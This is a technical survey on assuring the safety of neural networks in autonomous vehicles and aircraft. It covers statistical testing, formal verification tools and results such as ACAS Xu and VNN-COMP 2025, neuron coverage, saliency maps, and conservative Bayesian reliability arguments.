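A test set also loses its value if developers use it to choose between versions of a network. Suppose they train 20 versions, each with a true pfd of 10⁻³. Each has a 5% chance of passing all 2,995 tests by luck. If the versions fail on unrelated images, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes, and the developers will present that version.

Dividing α by the number of versions corrects for this. With 20 versions, the test needs 5,989 images instead of 2,995, and even with 1,000 versions it would need only about 9,900. The correction works only if the developers trained all the versions without looking at the test results. Once they use the failures to improve the network, they need new test data, as they do after a failed AMLAS verification.

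ImageNet shows how hard it is to explain a drop in accuracy after the fact. Researchers have reported results on the same validation images since 2012. In 2019 a group published ImageNet-V2, a new test set collected by closely following the original procedure. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku et al., 2024) reports that the accuracy of existing networks fell by 11% to 14% on this set. Years of reuse might have inflated the earlier scores, or the new images might differ from the old.

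Later research at least partly supports the second explanation. Anzaku et al. describe an analysis that found a statistical bias in the replication method and a smaller real decline. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop to a larger share of images with several correct labels. Network failures therefore explain only part of the drop, but the findings also weaken safety claims. If two teams can follow the same procedure and obtain such different results, a developer cannot assume that a carefully collected test set matches the operational profile to within one failure in 10,000.

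### Scenarios and importance sampling

In scenario-based testing, engineers divide the operational design domain into scenarios, such as a pedestrian crossing from the right, and vary details such as speed and distance within each. They can test rare scenarios as often as they like. They then weight each scenario's failure rate by its share of real encounters to obtain an overall probability of failure on demand (pfd).

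Suppose 1% of encounters happen at night in heavy rain. A random sample of 2,995 encounters would contain only about 30 of these. With scenario testing, engineers could run 299 such encounters and, if the network fails in none, conclude at 95% confidence that the miss rate in those conditions is at most 1%. The scenario then adds no more than 10⁻⁴ to the overall pfd. But if most encounters happen in dry daylight, limiting that scenario's contribution to 10⁻⁴ still takes nearly 30,000 tests. The result also depends on the assumed share of each scenario and leaves out any situation that nobody listed.

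Importance sampling takes the same idea further. Engineers choose a test distribution q that produces more failures than the operational profile Op, and then correct for the difference:

pfd = average of I(x) · Op(x) / q(x) over inputs x drawn from q.

Suppose one encounter in 1,000 involves a partly hidden pedestrian, and the network misses 10% of these people and nobody else. The pfd is 10⁻⁴, so 10,000 random tests would produce about one failure. If engineers instead run 1,000 tests and make half of the pedestrians partly hidden, they can expect 50 failures. Partly hidden pedestrians are 500 times as common in these tests as in reality, so each failure counts as 1/500. The estimated pfd is then (50 × 1/500) / 1,000 = 10⁻⁴. Random testing would need over 500,000 encounters to be equally precise.

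This efficiency depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the network also misses everyone carrying an umbrella, and that such people appear in one encounter in 2,000 and are never hidden. The true pfd is then 6 × 10⁻⁴. There is a 78% chance that none of the 500 ordinary tests includes an umbrella, and the engineers will then probably still report about 10⁻⁴, with a small margin of error. If exactly one test includes an umbrella, the estimate rises to about 2 × 10⁻³.

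Importance sampling also requires the probability of each input under the operational profile. Nobody can calculate that for a camera image, so engineers apply the method to quantities they can describe, such as distance, speed and lighting. They usually run these tests in a simulator, where they can set those quantities.

### Simulated and real failure rates

Testing in simulation puts nobody in danger, and the labels are correct because the program sets each pedestrian's position. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* recommends combining real tests with simulated ones because labelled data take so long to obtain. However, it is difficult to show that the network fails as often on real roads as in the simulator.

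A network can fail in reality for reasons that the simulator leaves out, such as glare or a dirty lens. Let d be the probability that it fails in a real encounter but passes when engineers recreate the same encounter in the simulator. Then

real pfd ≤ simulated pfd + d.

To claim a pfd of 10⁻⁴, a developer could allow half of it for failures in the simulator and half for d. Showing that d is at most 5 × 10⁻⁵ at 95% confidence takes about 60,000 real encounters, each with a simulated copy, and no case in which only the real test fails. That is twice as many as testing the claim directly would require. Simulation can reduce the number only if engineers have other grounds for trusting the simulator, such as separate tests of its camera model.

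Some evidence suggests that such trust can be justified for conventional software. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that predictions from representative tests had held up in later industrial use. The reactor's operator and its regulator also agreed that their simulator produced realistic demands, but those demands were sensor readings, which are much easier to simulate than a street.

Comparing a simulator's predictions with real tests requires far fewer tests when failures are common. If a simulator predicts that a detector will miss 10% of pedestrians in heavy rain, 100 staged encounters are enough to expose a large error in the prediction. Agreement would support using the simulator to find weaknesses and compare designs in similar conditions. It would be weak evidence about failures that occur once in 10,000 encounters, which may have different causes. Even this smaller comparison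 has not been made for SMIRK, because it runs only in a simulator.

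## Evidence from inside the network: proofs, coverage and explanations

Engineers who have a network's weights can sometimes go beyond testing and prove how it behaves over a whole range of inputs, because a network with fixed weights is a formula. Such proofs come closest to the white-box, analytical arguments that Kurd and Kelly called for in 2003. Neuron coverage and explanations also use the network's internals but support much weaker claims.

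### What a proof states

A proof about a network f has this form:

for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) lies in a set Y.

The engineer chooses a set of inputs, X, and a set of acceptable outputs, Y. X might contain every situation in which another aircraft is close and directly ahead, and Y every output that recommends a turn. A program called a verifier then searches for a counterexample, an input in X whose output falls outside Y. If it proves that none exists, the network's output is in Y for every input in X, including inputs that nobody would have thought to test.

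A very small network shows how this works. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y = h₁ + h₂.

ReLU, a common function for neurons, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose that y must never exceed 1.

The quickest check uses intervals. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The same goes for h₂, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows both neurons to reach 1 together. That is impossible, since each input would have to be larger than the other.

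Splitting the problem into two cases solves this. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ is 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ is smaller than x₂, then h₁ is 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the property holds.

If the limit were 0.99, the property would be false, because the input (1, 0) gives an output of 1. Random testing could easily miss this. If inputs are drawn evenly from the whole range, only one in 10,000 gives an output above 0.99, so 1,000 tests would have a 90% chance of finding no violation.

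### How verifiers work

Each ReLU neuron is either active or inactive, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that checking properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast on every network. But a verifier can often rule out most of the cases without examining them.

Their program, also called Reluplex, is a constraint solver. It treats the network as a set of equations and searches for values that satisfy them but violate the property. It lets some neurons temporarily break the ReLU rule and repairs them one at a time, splitting on a neuron only after repairing it five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of values each neuron can take. After it had split on about 10% of the neurons, the narrower ranges often settled all the others.

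Bound propagation works forward through the network and calculates limits for each layer from those of the layer before. Intervals are the simplest version. A better one encloses each ReLU between straight lines. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. In the small network, with d = x₁ − x₂, this gives

y ≤ (d + 1)/2 + (−d + 1)/2 = 1.

The two d's cancel, which proves the property without any splitting. In larger networks the lines usually leave some slack, which grows from layer to layer.

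Branch and bound combines the two ideas. The verifier calculates bounds and, if they are too loose, splits the input range or a neuron's cases in two and recalculates the bounds for each half. It drops every part for which the bounds prove the property. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tools have converged on this approach and compute linear bounds on graphics processors.

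Randomised smoothing only needs to run the network. Engineers add random noise to an image many times, run the network on each noisy copy, and take the most common answer as the output of a new, "smoothed" classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that this answer stays the same for any change to the image smaller than

σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

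Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and p, which is above one half, is a lower limit on the probability of the most common answer. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values.

Suppose that colour values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and the network classifies all of 1,000 noisy copies as "pedestrian". Then p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the guarantee covers changes up to about 1.23. This is enough for one colour value to change from 0 to 1, but if the change is spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, the guarantee covers less than one of the usual 255 brightness steps per value.

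The remaining 0.1% is the chance that the guarantee is false, so an engineer who certifies 10,000 images this way should allow for about ten false guarantees. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, which would have to run the network 10,000 times a second to process ten frames a second.

| Method | If it succeeds | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint solving with case splits | Certainty, or a counterexample | It runs out of time |
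| Bound propagation alone | Certainty | The property may still be true |
| Branch and bound | Certainty, or a counterexample | It runs out of time |
| Randomised smoothing | A guarantee with a known chance of being false | No guarantee for that image |

"Certainty" in this table assumes that the verifier has no bugs and calculates exactly.

### The ACAS Xu study

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers stored its recommendations in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. From five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, it scores five recommendations: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.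 The system chooses which network to use based on the previous recommendation and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties with Reluplex.

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
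| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4. If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never recommends "clear of conflict" | Both proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. The advice is consistent within a given region | Each proved for one network | 89 hours |
| 7. With a large vertical separation, the network never recommends a strong turn | No answer | – |
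| 8. With a large vertical separation, "weak left" is followed only by "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for the one network tested | 11 hours |

A network that violates a property is not always hazardous. The 35 networks violated property 2 because they tend to repeat the previous recommendation, which can be a turn even when the intruder is far away. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable. The counterexample to property 8, however, was a real discrepancy between the network and the original table. Simulations had already shown the same problem, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

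The study was a large advance on earlier dedicated tools, which had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Reluplex settled each of eight simpler properties within 93 seconds, while the best of five general-purpose solvers settled only three of them within four hours.

The proof time depended heavily on how many inputs a proof had to cover. Katz and colleagues also checked whether small changes to a chosen input could alter the recommendation. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds when each value could change by up to 0.01, and 4 hours when it could change by up to 0.1.

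### What verifiers could handle in 2025

By July 2025, the ACAS Xu properties were easy to check. The annual competition VNN-COMP includes them as 186 problems, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three of the seven tools solved all 186, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47.

The next table gives results for α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the competition. "Solved" includes both proofs and counterexamples.

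| Network | Parameters | Property | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, which classifies photographs | 138 million | Same answer after small changes to anything from one pixel to all of them | 18 of 18 |
| Two residual networks for small images in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same answer after small changes to the image | 129 of 200 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same answer after changing each colour value by at most 1/255 | 125 of 200 |
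| A simplified YOLO object detector | Greatly reduced | At least one box still identifies the same object | 61 of 72 |
| Three road-sign classifiers with mostly binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same sign after small changes to the image | 43 of 45, all counterexamples |

α,β-CROWN produced 17 proofs about VGG16, a network with 138 million parameters. SMIRK's pedestrian detector has only about 7.5 million. *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) states that formally verifying networks with large numbers of parameters is not practical. The VGG16 proofs refute that claim if it is taken literally.

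The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a proof will be. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, yet more than a third of the problems about them remained unsolved. Difficulty depends more on the type of calculation in each layer and the number of neurons that can switch between active and inactive within the chosen set of inputs, so a proof about a huge network can be easy if only one pixel may change.

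Winther and Fredriksen's claim is more accurate for broad properties of full-size detectors. The competition's YOLO detector takes 52-by-52-pixel images, and the benchmark replaces most of the original network with a much smaller one. The transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

These solution rates don't measure the share of ordinary images a verifier could handle. The α,β-CROWN team itself proposed the residual-network and transformer problems. To make the tests harder, it removed images that a simple method could verify. For the transformers, it also removed images for which it could easily find a counterexample.

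The 2025 figures probably understate what is possible now. Wooding (2026) announced in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* that results from the next competition would be presented in Lisbon in July 2026.

### False proofs and rounding errors

Verifiers can have bugs. To check for them, the competition included SoundnessBench, a set of 50 problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, so any claimed proof is wrong. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, claimed to prove 12 of them, and a tool called CORA claimed to prove 18. The winning tool found all 50 counterexamples, though its team had proposed the benchmark.

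Some tools also report success without a proof. SobolBox samples many inputs, searches for worse ones near the extremes, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes this answer as unsound, meaning it can be wrong. On a set of problems about classifying sentences, it reported 795 properties as true. When the organisers allowed for tiny rounding differences, counterexamples from other tools refuted 382 of them. Even a well-directed search can therefore miss many violations in small networks, since these had just 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters.

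For the residual networks, the tool NNV reported proofs for 190 of 200 problems, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29, so at least 19 of NNV's proofs must conflict with a counterexample. One NNV mode gives only a probabilistic guarantee, and Kaulen and colleagues do not specify whether that mode produced the conflicting answers. An assessor who receives a "verified" result needs to know which method produced it.

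Even a correct proof may apply to a slightly different network from the one in the vehicle, because mathematicians reason about exact real numbers, whereas computers round after each step. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 leaves it unchanged, so then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Different processors can add numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on each.

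Kaulen and colleagues encountered this problem in the competition, where some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore published two sets of scores, one of which allows a difference of one in a million. Reluplex has a related weakness. It uses rounded arithmetic for speed and corrects errors when they build up, but its developers acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct answer.

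Engineers can reduce the risk by proving a stricter property than they need, for example that an output stays below 0.99 when the limit is 1. They should also verify the converted version of the network that runs in the vehicle. Kaulen and colleagues eventually want every tool to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

### From a correct recommendation to a safe flight

Whether a turn prevents a collision depends on how fast the aircraft responds and what the network recommends a second later, so a proof that the network recommends the turn does not establish that the turn will prevent a collision. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analysed the 45 networks together with the motion of the aircraft.

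They started from every possible near collision, meaning two aircraft at the same altitude less than 500 feet apart, and worked backwards one second at a time to see whether normal flight could lead there. To make this manageable, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a finite grid and ran the network on every relevant grid point. They also assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with every recommendation and an intruder that flies straight, all of which favoured the system.

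The method usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the collisions also occurred when Bak and Tran replayed them without rounding. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In another, the system switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the angle to the intruder had jumped from −180 to +180 degrees, which are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range.

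Bak and Tran proved safety at restricted speeds for a version of the system that rounds its inputs. One proof fixed the two aircraft's speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second and took about a minute. Another allowed the intruder any speed in its range but required the aircraft using the system to fly at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 1,100 to 1,300 km/h), faster than an airliner normally cruises. That proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, they found another collision involving the original networks.

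Random simulation was much worse at finding these cases. It found about 17 collisions in each batch of 1.5 million encounters at constant altitude, and about seven in 100 batches of the same size when the altitude difference was shrinking. All the simulated collisions at constant altitude involved an aircraft slower than 453 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one at 882. Bak and Tran drew speeds and angles evenly from the permitted ranges rather than from an operational profile, so these counts are not collision rates for real flights.

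*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses a proof about a network to show that the system it controls is safe. The method starts with a control envelope, a rule that states which actions are safe in each situation, and a mathematical proof that any controller obeying the rule keeps the system safe indefinitely. It then translates the rule into a property of the network that a verifier can check. If the verifier proves that the network always chooses an action within the envelope, the safety proof applies to the network too.

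For example, a car may be closing on a slower one at 10 metres per second. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared and makes a new decision every second. If it keeps its speed for one more second, it uses up 10 metres of the gap, and then needs another 10 to match the slower car's speed. Keeping its speed is therefore within the envelope only if the gap is more than 20 metres, so the verifier has to prove that the network brakes whenever the gap is 20 metres or less. Similar conditions apply at every other speed.

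Teuber and colleagues applied the method to networks for vertical collision avoidance. They proved some scenarios safe for an unlimited time and mapped the unsafe regions in others. Earlier tools that track a network and its surroundings through time typically cover only a few seconds. The new method requires an envelope already proved safe, and the proof is only as reliable as its model of how the vehicles move.

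### Proofs about images

The inputs of a collision-avoidance network are distances, angles and speeds, so engineers can describe a dangerous situation directly. For a network that takes camera images, they usually prove local robustness instead, meaning that the network's answer for a chosen image stays the same as long as no colour value changes by more than δ.

This does not show that the answer was right to begin with. A network that always answers "no pedestrian" is perfectly robust.

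The proof also covers very few of the images that a camera will record. In the transformer problems, δ is 1/255, a single step of brightness. When a pedestrian in a dark coat moves 10 centimetres against a light background, the pixels at the edge of the coat change by far more than that, so a proof about one video frame does not cover the next. Another set of problems in the competition deals with camera movement. Verifiers solved almost all of them, but the movements are of the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

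Proving that the network detects every pedestrian would require a specification of what a pedestrian is in terms of pixels, and no such specification exists. Rueß and Burton (2022) explain in *Safe AI* that the problem is more general, because many automated systems operate in an open context, an environment that nobody can describe completely enough to state the right behaviour for every condition. A faster verifier would not help, because it would still have no property to check.

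One way round this is to use a second network that generates images. In one set of competition problems, a generator takes a distance and four other numbers and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. Another network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier analyses both as a single network with five inputs and checks whether the estimate stays close to the input distance. Three tools solved all 21 problems, proving 9 of the properties and refuting 12.

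Such a proof concerns a property that matters on the road and covers a continuous range of scenes, but it holds only for images that the generator can produce. If the generator has never learned to produce images of vehicles in fog or with an open boot, the proof does not cover those cases. The safety case therefore also needs evidence that the generator, which is itself a learned component, covers the operational design domain.

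Local proofs can still be useful. A counterexample shows engineers a weakness they can investigate. Proofs around many images can also help estimate the probability of failure on demand, if engineers know how often real inputs fall near those images.

### Neuron coverage

The inventors of neuron coverage, the share of neurons that the tests activate, modelled it on structural coverage of ordinary code.

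The small network from the beginning of the section shows why high coverage is weak evidence of safety. Suppose its output must stay below 0.9. The input (0.5, 0) activates the first neuron and (0, 0.5) the second, so these two tests achieve 100% coverage. Both give an output of 0.5, but the untested input (1, 0) gives 1. The same active neuron can contribute to a safe or a dangerous output, depending on its value and the values of the other neurons.

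In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether coverage helps to find faults in practice. They modified programs that generate misleading inputs so that the inputs would also increase neuron coverage. The resulting tests found fewer defects, looked less natural and pushed the network towards a narrower range of answers.

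Earlier studies had reported that tests with high coverage found many faults. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) think the tests probably found these faults because the programs in those studies were searching for inputs that fool the network, rather than because of their high coverage.

Low coverage may still be worth investigating. If no test activates a large group of neurons, the test set may lack some kind of input that was present in training. But a safety case can't use high coverage as evidence that dangerous failures are rare, because no one has established a relationship between coverage and the frequency of such failures.

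### Explanations as safety evidence

Explanation methods are meant to show why a network gave a particular answer. For images, the result is often a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the output. A map that highlights a detected pedestrian and not a nearby lamp post looks reassuring.

Such maps can expose faults that don't show up in test scores. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined an image classifier that was good at recognising horses. The heat maps showed that it often relied on a source tag in the corner of the picture. When they added the tag to a photograph of a car, the classifier reported a horse. The test set had not revealed the problem because its horse pictures carried the same tag.

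A reassuring saliency map is weak evidence that a network uses the features the map highlights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced trained weights with random numbers and compared the resulting maps with the originals. This destroys what the network has learned, so the maps should change completely, but with some popular methods they hardly changed. Those methods mostly trace outlines in the picture, and an outline of a pedestrian looks like a sensible explanation whether or not the network uses it.

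Even an accurate explanation may apply to only one input. In the small network, at the input (0.6, 0.2), increasing x₁ raises the output and increasing x₂ lowers it. At (0.2, 0.6), the effects are reversed. An engineer who saw only the first explanation would draw the wrong conclusion about half of all inputs.

Explanations such as heat maps could help SMIRK's developers test the suspicion that its anomaly check rejected the construction worker because of the work clothes. The developers could then add people in such clothes to the training data. The maps would not show how often the new version still misses such people, so the developers would have to run the tests again.

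Winther and Fredriksen argue that, because testing is limited, engineers need to know or control the inner workings of safety-critical AI. An explanation can meet that need if it is complete. The small network, for example, calculates the distance between its two inputs, |x₁ − x₂|. This describes its behaviour for every input, and the limit of 1 follows from it. An explanation of a pedestrian detector would have to be equally complete to support a similar claim. Finding some neurons that respond to legs or faces is not enough, because other neurons might override them when the person is carrying an umbrella.

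## How prior evidence changes the amount of testing needed

A proof or a sound development record can give an assessor some confidence in a component before random testing starts. If the assessor can express that confidence as a probability, it may greatly reduce the number of tests needed to support a claim. Many development practices aim at correct software, while safety requirements limit the probability of failure. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, observed that engineers rarely connect these two forms of reasoning.

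### A component that may have no faults

Let h be the assessor's prior probability that the component is fault-free, meaning that its pfd is 0 and it never fails dangerously. Otherwise it has some unknown pfd, q. If it passes n independent tests, the chance that it survives t further demands is

(h + (1 − h)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵗ) / (h + (1 − h)(1 − q)ⁿ).

The denominator is the chance of passing the tests. The numerator is the chance of passing them and then surviving t more demands.

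The assessor does not know q and therefore uses the value that makes the result lowest. A component with a high pfd would probably have failed during the tests, and one with a very low pfd will probably survive the further demands, so the worst value lies in between. With h = 0.5, 1,000 tests and 10,000 further demands, the worst value is about 0.0003. A component with that pfd has a 75% chance of passing the tests and a 5% chance of surviving the further demands.

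The guaranteed chance of surviving a period ten times as long as the tests is about 0.60 if h is 0.5 and about 0.96 if h is 0.95. If h is 0, the guarantee is 0 no matter how many tests the component has passed, because the assessor has not ruled out any pfd, however high. Littlewood and Strigini's formula, t₀ / (t₀ + t), gives 1 in 11 for the same period, but it assumes particular prior beliefs that an assessor may be unable to justify.

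*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how large h must be for various periods. The table applies the paper's results to a component that must survive 10,000 further demands.

| Failure-free tests | h needed for a 90% chance of survival | h needed for 95% | h needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
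| 2,000 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 20,000 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| 50,000 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 250,000 | 0.009 | 0.07 | 0.53 |

An assessor who wants a 95% chance of survival needs 50,000 tests if h is 0.5 but only 1,000 if h is 0.93. This puts numbers on Kurd and Kelly's idea that acceptability depends on the kind of argument, because a convincing proof can justify a higher h than a list of completed activities. The first row also shows that when the prediction extends far beyond the tests, h has to be almost as high as the final claim, so the tests contribute little.

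### The worst prior that fits the evidence

This calculation is a simple case of conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every range of pfd values. Few assessors have evidence for so much detail, so they often choose a convenient distribution, such as one that treats all values as equally likely. Zhao and colleagues warn that this adds unjustified assumptions and can make the result dangerously optimistic.

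In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. The analysis then uses whichever distribution consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable answer. Zhao and colleagues list several possible starting beliefs: a probability that the pfd is 0, a probability that it is below some limit, an upper limit on its average, and a minimum chance of passing a given number of tests.

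Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a component's pfd is at most 10⁻⁵ and wants 95% confidence that it is at most 10⁻³. The worst prior puts the 90% at exactly 10⁻⁵, because a better component would be more likely to pass the tests. It puts the other 10% just above 10⁻³, where the component breaks the limit but is as likely as possible to pass. After n successful tests, confidence in the claim is at least

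0.9(1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ / (0.9(1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − 10⁻³)ⁿ).

This reaches 95% after 755 tests, compared with 2,995 in the calculation without prior evidence. Other levels of initial confidence give the following results.

| Initial confidence that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁵ | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence that it is at most 10⁻³ |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 5,190 |
| 50% | about 2,970 |
| 80% | about 1,570 |
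| 90% | about 755 |
| 95% | none |

An assessor with little initial confidence in a component needs more tests than the usual formula requires, because the formula is based on how often a bad component would pass and leaves out how likely the component was to be bad before testing.

The same reasoning applies to road deaths. American drivers have about one fatal accident in 100 million miles. Without prior evidence, a developer would need 275 million fatality-free miles to show with 95% confidence that an automated vehicle does as well. Bishop and colleagues report that 69 million miles would be enough for an assessor who was already 90% confident that the vehicle was a hundred times safer than American drivers. That much prior confidence would be hard to justify, and 69 million miles is still a very long test.

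The worst prior depends on the claim. In the example with 10⁻³, the pfd that most weakens the claim is just above that limit, whereas for surviving the next 10,000 demands it is about 0.0003. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) solves the survival problem for any number of stated beliefs and past failures. The worst prior always puts all the probability of each range at a single point. As the assessor adds more detailed beliefs, the result approaches that of ordinary Bayesian inference. Salako and Muhammad stress that the result is conservative only for the chosen claim, data and statistical model.

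The model usually treats demands as independent, but Salako and Muhammad cite work in which small departures from independence significantly affected the conservative results.

The records also have to distinguish between kinds of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can wrongly allow a manoeuvre or wrongly interrupt one. In an invented log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor makes each mistake twice. If the log recorded only the total of four failures, an assessor would not know how many were of each kind. The paper shows that even deliberately cautious use of such incomplete data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

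### When the pfd is not zero

A network that recognises objects in images almost certainly has faults, although a simple program might have none. SMIRK's detector missed 191 pedestrian images in its internal tests, so nobody can claim that it never misses one. The assessor can instead let h be the probability that the pfd is at most some small value e.

The worst prior then assumes that a good component has a pfd of exactly e. The guaranteed chance of surviving t further demands becomes

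(1 − e)ᵗ × (the guarantee for a component that may be fault-free).

The first factor limits the claim however many tests the component has passed. The second comes from the earlier calculation and uses the same h, n and t. The next table uses h = 0.95, e = 10⁻⁴ and a future period ten times as long as the testing period. If the pfd could be 0, the guarantee would be 0.96 in every row.

| Failure-free tests | Further demands | Guaranteed chance of survival |
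|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.00004 |

Claims of failure-free operation therefore cannot cover many more than 1/e demands. Even certainty that the pfd is at most e guarantees only a 37% chance of surviving 1/e demands and a 5% chance of surviving 3/e. It guarantees a 95% chance of surviving only about 0.05/e demands, or about 500 when e is 10⁻⁴. A camera that delivers ten frames a second produces 500 images in less than a minute, so the definition of a demand again matters a great deal.

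More tests do not raise this limit, because the stated beliefs do not distinguish a pfd of e from a lower one. Bishop and colleagues give the example of an assessor who starts with e = 10⁻³. After a billion successful demands, the calculation would still treat 10⁻³ as the best pfd the component could have, a prediction they call neither useful nor credible.

The assessor can solve this by also stating beliefs about lower pfd values. Suppose the component in the table has passed 100,000 tests and must survive 10,000 more demands. The guaranteed probability that it will do so is 37%. If the assessor can also justify a 60% prior probability that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁶, the guarantee rises to 97%. This improvement depends entirely on the 60% prior, for which the assessor needs separate evidence.

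### Turning evidence about a network into a prior

Zhao and colleagues proposed a two-step safety argument for neural networks. Evidence from development and verification first justifies a partial prior, and failure-free operation then increases confidence through conservative Bayesian inference.

Zhao and colleagues divide a network's error rate into three parts. The first comes from choosing an unsuitable architecture and the second from imperfect training. The third remains even for the best possible network, because some images have no single correct label. They suggest that developers should aim to reduce the first two parts to 0, and that an assessor might have some confidence that this has been achieved. But the third part would still set a value of e. If this ambiguity caused one error in 1,000 images, a claim of a 95% chance of no errors could cover only about 50 images.

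They also show how a robustness proof could supply a prior. For example, a network might have one input, which can lie anywhere along a line. A verifier proves that the network's answer stays the same within certain distances of known examples, and these intervals cover 99.9% of the line. If the known answers are correct and every point is equally likely in use, the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most 10⁻³. The assessor then reduces confidence in this limit to allow for bugs in the verifier and for the possibility that the right answer changes within an interval.

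Zhao and colleagues leave the size of that reduction to expert judgement and call it an open problem. They illustrate the framework without applying it to a real system. The framework would be hard to apply to camera images, because proofs around known images cover only a tiny part of what the camera might record. The value of e would then be close to 1, and the prior would be of little use.

Dong and colleagues replace complete proofs with estimates. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and estimate two quantities for each: how often the component will meet inputs from that cell, and what share of them it will misclassify. The estimated pfd is the sum over all cells of

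(probability of meeting the cell) × (misclassification rate within it).

Dong and colleagues estimate the first quantity from data that should represent the operational profile, and the second by testing random points within the cell. The cells are narrower than the smallest distance between two examples with different labels, so they assume that every point in a cell has the same correct label. They tried the method on three artificial sets of points in a square.

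| Data | Cells | Error on the test set | Estimated pfd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.52% |

Dong and colleagues attribute the lower estimates to the networks' robustness. But if the data represent the operational profile, as they assume, the error on the test set is itself an estimate of the pfd, and robustness does not adequately explain why their estimate for the sparse data is almost ten times lower. The difference may come from how they treat cells that contain no labelled examples. They take the network's most common answer in such a cell as the correct one, so a cell in which the network is always wrong counts as free of errors. They acknowledge that the method makes a strong assumption about such regions.

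The margins of error also look too small. For the main example, the estimate is 0.4891% and the 97.5% upper bound is 0.4899%. The formula for the bound uses the square root of the variance, but the published bound matches a calculation that uses the variance itself. If the column labelled variance is correct, the bound should be about 0.88%.

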